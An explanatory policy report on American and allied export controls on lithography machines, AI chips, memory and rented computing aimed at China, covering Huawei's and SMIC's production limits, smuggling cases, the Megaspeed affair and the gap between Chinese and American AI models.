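Unlike Russia, China might be able to replace the chips it is denied with its own, since it has a large chip industry and the money to expand it. The United States and its allies have therefore withheld chipmaking machines as well as finished AI chips from China. The most important of these machines are lithography machines, which are probably the hardest of AI's inputs to replace.

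### What the machines do

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The narrowest line it can print depends mainly on its light:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can use, and k is a factor that chipmakers can push down to about 0.3. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and a layer of water that helps to raise the aperture to 1.35. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33:

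Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nm

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

Names such as "7 nm" label generations of chips and no longer match any measurement on them. The densest lines on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide. An EUV machine can print lines that narrow in one exposure, but an immersion machine can't.

A chipmaker without EUV has to use multiple patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Each exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The repeated exposures take a lot of machine time. ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), but it would finish only about 82 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures.

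The extra steps also create more opportunities for defects, which lower the yield, or the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre, then for a chip of A square centimetres:

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre on its 7 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware. That is roughly double TSMC's rate. Defects reduce yield more for large chips, such as AI chips. At SMIC's rate, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres would have a yield of 83 per cent. Each of the two 665-square-millimetre processors in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, would have a yield of 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at TSMC's rate.

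ASML has no competitor in EUV because the technology took decades to develop and most of the necessary suppliers already work for ASML. An American-led consortium began commercial development in 1997 and ASML joined in 1999, but chipmakers did not use the machines for commercial production until 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML to help pay for the work, while its Japanese rivals Canon and Nikon fell behind. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, from a network of 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The German company Zeiss makes the EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only for ASML, and ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else.

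### The controls, from Huawei to the whole industry

The United States first targeted individual companies. It put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and applied the foreign direct product rule to it a year later. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in September 2020, so Huawei needed a Chinese manufacturer, and SMIC was the obvious choice. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but the Dutch government blocked the sale in 2019 under American pressure. No EUV machine is known to have reached China through legal trade since.

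In December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List. The department would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only for chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. This left a large gap, because an immersion machine that prints 28 nm chips for cars can also print 7 nm chips for Huawei. The Bucy report had warned about this problem in 1976.

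On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole Chinese industry. It restricted finished AI chips and required a licence to supply American equipment to any Chinese factory making processors at 16 nm or below, or similarly advanced memory. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help those factories, and American toolmakers pulled their engineers out within days.

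American toolmakers lost business at once, but ASML and Tokyo Electron of Japan could keep selling until their own governments acted. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September. Many Chinese factories could still buy a slightly older ASML model, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips through multiple patterning. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, AI Futures Project reports, and accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's revenue from new machines in 2024.

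The next large measure came in December 2024, when the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and used the foreign direct product rule to cover Samsung and SK Hynix too. News of the plan had circulated since the summer, and Chinese companies used the delay to buy about 13 million stacks of HBM before the rule took effect, according to Epoch AI.

The second Trump administration added about eighty more Chinese companies to the Entity List in its first months. As *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes, it also asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from maintaining machines in China. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, but suspended that rule within weeks as part of a truce over rare-earth exports.

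Congress is now considering a stricter measure, the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026. It would stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China or servicing those already there, and would put up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States could impose its own. The Dutch government and members of parliament object to this, as European governments objected to Reagan's pipeline sanctions in 1982. In late November supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence law, but its text was still under negotiation, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 快科技.

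### What SMIC can make without EUV

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. The rules of October 2022 were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making chips this advanced. SMIC had not replaced any of the restricted machines, though many commentators took the phone as proof that the rules had failed. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies had bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions.

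The phone was also evidence of how much Huawei had lost. Its 2020 flagship had used a 5 nm processor from TSMC, but the 2023 model used a chip from an older generation, which TSMC had been making since 2018.

SMIC has improved its process since then but remains in that class. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at a 5 nm equivalent or worse until at least the end of the decade.

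Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its AI chips to nearly 40 per cent, from about 20 per cent a year earlier. That is close to the 39 per cent calculated above, although the figures are from different years. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses two processors of about 400 square millimetres each instead of 665 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to improve yield. At the same defect rate, the smaller processor would have a yield of 57 per cent. Huawei gets more working processors from each wafer but puts less silicon into each chip.

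### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Huawei designs most of China's domestic AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that it would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The fuller version of their study for Epoch AI gives these figures:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
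| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. The best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 runs at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. These are theoretical speeds, and Huawei's real disadvantage is probably larger because its software is less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

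Even this output depends heavily on foreign parts. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, despite the foreign direct product rule. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. For 2026 Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's output by the memory in each chip:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
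| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, but the stockpile of memory stacks is easier to check. A 910C needs eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese companies bought in 2024, so 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million chips, before any losses in assembly. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the purchases probably delayed the effect of the HBM controls by about two years.

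If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would be far lower. Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory makers are expanding quickly, which shrinks the first number, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which raises the second. By 2028 memory will therefore limit Huawei's production less, and lithography more. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

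The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This matches Epoch AI's numbers only when counting just the Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM. If all of Huawei's chips are included, a thirteenfold increase would bring it to half of Nvidia's 2026 level, though that is still far more than anyone expects in a year.

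Huawei plans to get around the lithography limit mainly by stacking one layer of processors on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of older transistors can match the density of one layer of newer ones, and the export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers together. But heat and defects make stacking much harder for a large AI chip than for a phone processor. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack much denser layers in 2028.

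### The data centre at Horinger

Satellite images offer a partly independent check on Huawei's position. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. It estimates each building's power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units, and uses moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. It then uses Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to work out which chips were probably inside.

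Cottier and Bye concluded that the Horinger site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They found just two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

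Older chips also need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An Nvidia B300 draws about 0.56 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Even if servers and networking doubled the Nvidia figure, Huawei would need nearly twice as much power. China has plenty of electricity, so the shortage of chips matters more. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

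### When China might have its own machines

China has begun to produce immersion DUV machines. Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was making them, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML delivers about 130 a year. The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28 nm chips in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm with multiple patterning, but it needs more testing. Many of its important components come from Japan, so an export control could still stop production.

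A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. In early 2025 a government project coordinated by Huawei completed a prototype in Shenzhen, with parts from older ASML machines and help from former ASML employees. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters described it that December. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

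In October 2026 another company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source built mostly from Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported an output of 15 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. South Korean specialists interviewed by Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* suspected that such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its controls were pointless. Experts doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

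Mass production also comes long after a first chip. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, 13 years before anyone used EUV commercially. AI Futures Project uses this history in two ways for its forecast. First, it matches China's current prototype to an ASML machine of similar quality and adds the time ASML then needed. ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from EUV demonstration machines to commercial 5 nm chips in 2020, so adding that to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. Second, it takes the time the whole industry needed and counts from the start of China's own effort.

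| Milestone in large-scale commercial use | Matching the machines | Matching the industries |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines making 7 nm chips | 2033–2036 | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese EUV machines making 5 nm chips | 2037–2039 | 2038–2044 |

These dates are based on one company's experience, and China could be faster. It knows which approach worked, it can take apart the ASML machines it owns, and the state will pay for development that no private investor would fund. AI could also speed up the research, which these dates don't account for. But China lacks suppliers as good as Zeiss, and makes almost none of the light-sensitive chemicals used even in DUV. It seems plausible that China will make a few working EUV chips in the early 2030s, but production on the scale that AI needs will probably take several years longer.

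### Did the controls delay China or speed it up?

ASML and other critics argue that the controls are self-defeating because they create a market for Chinese toolmakers. The strongest evidence is that Chinese chipmakers avoided domestic lithography machines while they could still buy foreign ones. SMEE, a state-backed lithography company founded in 2002, made a 90 nm machine that almost nobody bought. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use domestic lithography equipment in its factories. A toolmaker needs customers who will run its machines for years and report problems, and Chinese toolmakers lacked such customers.

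The controls helped to create customers for Chinese toolmakers. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei began supporting these companies, and the equipment maker SiCarrier grew out of that effort in 2021. SMIC is now testing Chinese immersion lithography machines. Domestic suppliers provided 35 per cent of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Naura, the largest of them, earned more than four times as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in the whole of 2020, and has become the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker.

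Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign tools. Its government has funded lithography since 2002 and made EUV an official goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch blocked SMIC's machine. Since the end of 2025 it has required new factory capacity to use at least 50 per cent domestic equipment, which would raise Chinese suppliers' share with or without American pressure. Progress has been slowest in lithography, the strongest chokepoint. Chinese companies supply only 18 per cent of lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging, compared with more than 40 per cent of the equipment for etching and for depositing thin films, where several foreign firms had competed.

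The number of years SMIC trails TSMC is a better measure of delay than the domestic share, which a factory can raise by buying worse machines, without making better chips. SMIC began mass-producing 14 nm chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent. It was about five years behind with the 7 nm phone chip of 2023. It still has not matched the 5 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2020, so that lag is already six years. The gap might have widened anyway, since each generation is harder than the last, but SMIC's managers include veterans of TSMC and Samsung who could have used EUV machines well.

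The controls have probably kept China's best chips several years behind, but they have probably also given Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to find. The delay came first, while the benefit to China will come mostly in the 2030s, if the new machines work. This timing suits a government that mainly wants a lead in AI over the next few years, but it is worse for anyone who hopes to use the same chokepoint to restrain AI for decades.

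The MATCH Act would push this trade-off further. A ban on servicing would threaten the ASML machines that make all of China's advanced chips, and five or even 20 Chinese machines a year could not replace them. Some Chinese factories, however, already keep older machines running with independent engineers and grey-market spare parts. A ban would also remove Chinese chipmakers' main reason for preferring ASML, that its machines work better than Chinese ones.

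## AI chips and rented computing denied to China

Chinese factories can't yet make enough AI chips for the country's developers, who still rely heavily on foreign ones. These developers have bought chips weak enough to export legally, obtained smuggled ones and rented others in data centres outside China. The United States has restricted each of these practices at some point, but it has also reversed some of its decisions. In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese models were still only months behind the best American ones.

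### How the rules measure a chip

The rules of October 2022 required a licence for a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for processing power and the other for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. That speed matters because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips.

The measure of processing power is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

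The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, so the result is the same. For chips where the results differ, the highest counts.

The 2022 thresholds were 4,800 on this measure and 600 gigabytes a second for connections. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but slower connections, and it later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Slow connections leave a chip waiting for data, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

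A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without that test, a buyer could have combined many small chips that were each under the limit.

| Requirement for data-centre chips | TPP | Performance density |
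|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to the government before export | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notice to the government before export | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has an area of about 814 square millimetres:

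TPP: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Performance density: 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Training depends mainly on processing power. But when a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running models for customers. The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory.

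### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

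In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory, in return for a 25 per cent share. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

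The Bureau of Industry and Security allows a company to send China no more than half the volume of a chip that it sells in the United States. It also requires an independent laboratory to test the chips and the applicant to list any remote users.

Supporters of these sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software and take customers from Huawei. That argument would be strong if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, but memory and manufacturing problems limit its output, so an imported H200 probably adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The addition would be large, since an H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20 and about twice the speed of Huawei's best Ascend 950.

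### The AI Diffusion Rule

Restrictions on shipments to China left Chinese companies free to use chips elsewhere. The Biden administration tried to control where the chips went worldwide with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups:

- **The United States and 18 close allies**, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could receive chips almost freely.
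- **Most other countries**, each of which could receive 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- **China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo**, which remained largely cut off.

Companies that Washington approved as data-centre operators could exceed a country's cap, but they had to meet security standards and keep most of their AI computing in the first group of countries. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the cap. The rule also required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accept security conditions.

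Nvidia and several governments objected, especially those in the middle group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied, because the rule had also written older official guidance into law.

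The rule's critics reasonably complained that it restricted India and Poland in order to stop diversion to China. But dropping the caps removed a check on chip imports by countries such as Malaysia, just as Chinese demand for data centres there was growing. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) describes how Chinese companies turned to South-East Asia because they could not buy Nvidia's best chips at home.

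### Why renting was legal

For years, US export controls did not cover rented computing. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model by renting chips in Johor, Malaysia, that it could not legally import.

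On 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries. Lawyers told Liu that this clarified existing law. The reminder did not stop a Malaysian or Singaporean company from buying the chips and renting them to Chinese customers. BIS also told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

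### The rule of November 2026

The United States restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The headquarters of the ultimate parent company counts too, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

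In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is small by current standards. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million TPP, since an H800 has the same processing power as an H100. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's main training, so 760 chips would need about five months to repeat it:

2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours

At 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, as assumed earlier, 760 H100s would deliver about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/330 of the computation in the run with 100,000 B300s. The threshold therefore allows experiments and the training of a late-2024 model, but not frontier training.

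An operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between sites, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. This part of the rule will probably restrain training more than everyday use, because a large training run needs that kind of link, while separate sites can serve customers by each running their own copy of a model.

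The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. Morrison Foerster explain that an operator may need a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers with chips it originally bought for someone else, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule still applies if the chips are put into foreign-made servers. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

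A second part of the rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. A third part finally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. BIS replaced a worldwide system of caps with checks on particular customers and those five countries. The "super intelligence" in the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is the administration's name for AI, and the rule covers the same chips as earlier rules.

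The exceptions may be hard to police. The rule does not cover computing for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. Large Chinese internet companies run such systems and also train language models, often on the same kinds of chips, so an operator has to find out what its tenant is doing. Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026), because chips that never leave the country are not exports. A bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

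The first effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for such projects. The companies were partly reacting to uncertainty about what BIS would license, much as banks avoided business with Iran after a few large fines.

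There is also a case for letting Chinese companies rent computing power, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes, while nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. Renting therefore gives Washington leverage that it loses if Chinese companies turn to smuggled or Huawei chips. But if a customer has already copied a finished model to its own computers, ending the rental only prevents it from training later models on the rented chips.

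### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there was little direct evidence. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company records and interviews, and found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025.

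Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much higher figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If servers and cooling double the electricity that the chips need, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million H100s, or enough B300s to match the computing power of about 1.3 million H100s. Either would exceed all the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 chips, and would be between 5 and 7 per cent of its May estimate for the world.

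Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made. If a Taiwanese server travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Ordinary servers can explain some of this gap, since the customs category includes them, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a machine with eight advanced AI chips.

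They put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that is:

11,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips

If these were all B300s, they would need about 0.6 gigawatts, including servers and cooling, which is well under half of the total estimate. The rest must come from earlier years, other routes or the firm's private data, which it sells to subscribers and which outsiders can't check. Some of the expensive servers in the public figures could also contain H200s that Washington had licensed. The figures are good evidence of a large trade through third countries, but weaker evidence of how much of it was illegal.

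In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) reports on purchasing records from institutions that American companies may not supply. These records are proof that restricted buyers obtain chips, but they are little help in estimating the total.

Prosecutors have brought several cases, and the sums have grown:

- In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over a scheme that sent about 400 A100s to China.
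- In December 2025 it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.
- In March 2026 it charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Prosecutors said that an Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers through the scheme, and that at least $510 million of them had gone to China within a few weeks in 2025.

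The methods resemble those that Iranian and Russian buyers used. AI servers should be easier to trace than missile parts because they are bulky and end up in a data centre, but only if inspectors look for them. If the charges in the Super Micro case are correct, hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment got past the controls in weeks.

### The Megaspeed affair

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Such renting was legal before November 2026. American officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent chips to China itself, which would have been illegal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the company's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion.

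The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the American case as a criminal investigation, which was still open in mid-November 2026.

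Megaspeed denies breaking the law. It says inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, and Nvidia says investigators "debunked" the claims in 2025 (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Megaspeed has since begun an internal investigation (The National, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation*, 2026).

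Even if every chip was where it was supposed to be, Chinese developers could have been using all of them remotely. An inspector who counts servers in Malaysia can confirm that nobody has smuggled them, but not who is training a model on them. The new rule tries to address this by requiring exporters and data centres to identify the customers.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed until August 2025 and is not related to him. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations smears, and Singapore said its inquiry did not concern espionage. *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (PBS News, 2026) reported that Nvidia's board reinstated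 Jensen Huang on 23 November and that Trump said the board had done what his administration wanted. Three House committees and the Senate Banking Committee planned to question him, according to *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026).

The scandal also exposed a dispute within the administration over enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. A few days later, BIS issued the remote-access rule and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump suggested that Commerce might have delayed to protect relations with China, which would mean that the department had the legal power to act sooner and chose not to use it.

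### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model, released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the frontier, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, estimated about eight months. Such estimates depend partly on the choice of tests, since developers can prepare for well-known public ones.

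Chinese developers say that they are short of chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote vast amounts to research. He saw a 20 per cent chance or less of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. DeepSeek also attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's general knowledge to a smaller amount of training. Companies have an incentive to blame a shortage for their weaknesses, but these statements fit the production figures.

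Efficiency explains part of how they keep up. According to Egan, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. A developer with a fixed supply of chips, and 1/r of the leader's computing power, could therefore match the leader after:

delay in months = 8 × log₂(r)

Under the formula, a developer with half the leader's computing power is eight months behind. The largest Chinese data centres have about a fourteenth of the capacity of the largest American one, which would mean a delay of about 30 months, but the measured gap is much shorter. Data-centre size is only a rough guide, since no company uses a whole site for a single training run, and China's supply of chips has been growing. Even so, Chinese developers are probably getting help that the formula leaves out.

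One source of help is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It takes far less computing power than reaching the same ability independently. DeepSeek's R1 appeared little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well. Egan notes a widespread belief that R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation or through informal conversations. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, although the developer still needs chips to train the new model and serve its users.

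Rented and smuggled chips help more directly, because they give a Chinese developer the same hardware its American rivals use. Companies rarely disclose where they trained a model, so it is hard to say how far these chips explain why the gap is narrow. If rented chips have been important, the November rule should slow Chinese training from 2027, as existing contracts end.

### What the gap can and can't reveal

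Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, so the seven-month gap does not measure the delay they have caused, and its small size does not show that they have failed. Chinese developers might have been seven months behind anyway because American companies started earlier and spent more. It is also possible that, without the controls, Chinese developers would have caught up or taken the lead, in which case the controls have achieved a great deal.

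Comparing the years before and after the controls doesn't settle whether they slowed Chinese AI, because almost no relevant data predates them. The first chip rules came out less than eight weeks before ChatGPT, and Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023. The controls also took effect gradually. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and they could rent better chips throughout. The models of early 2026 therefore reflect a much looser embargo than the one now in force.

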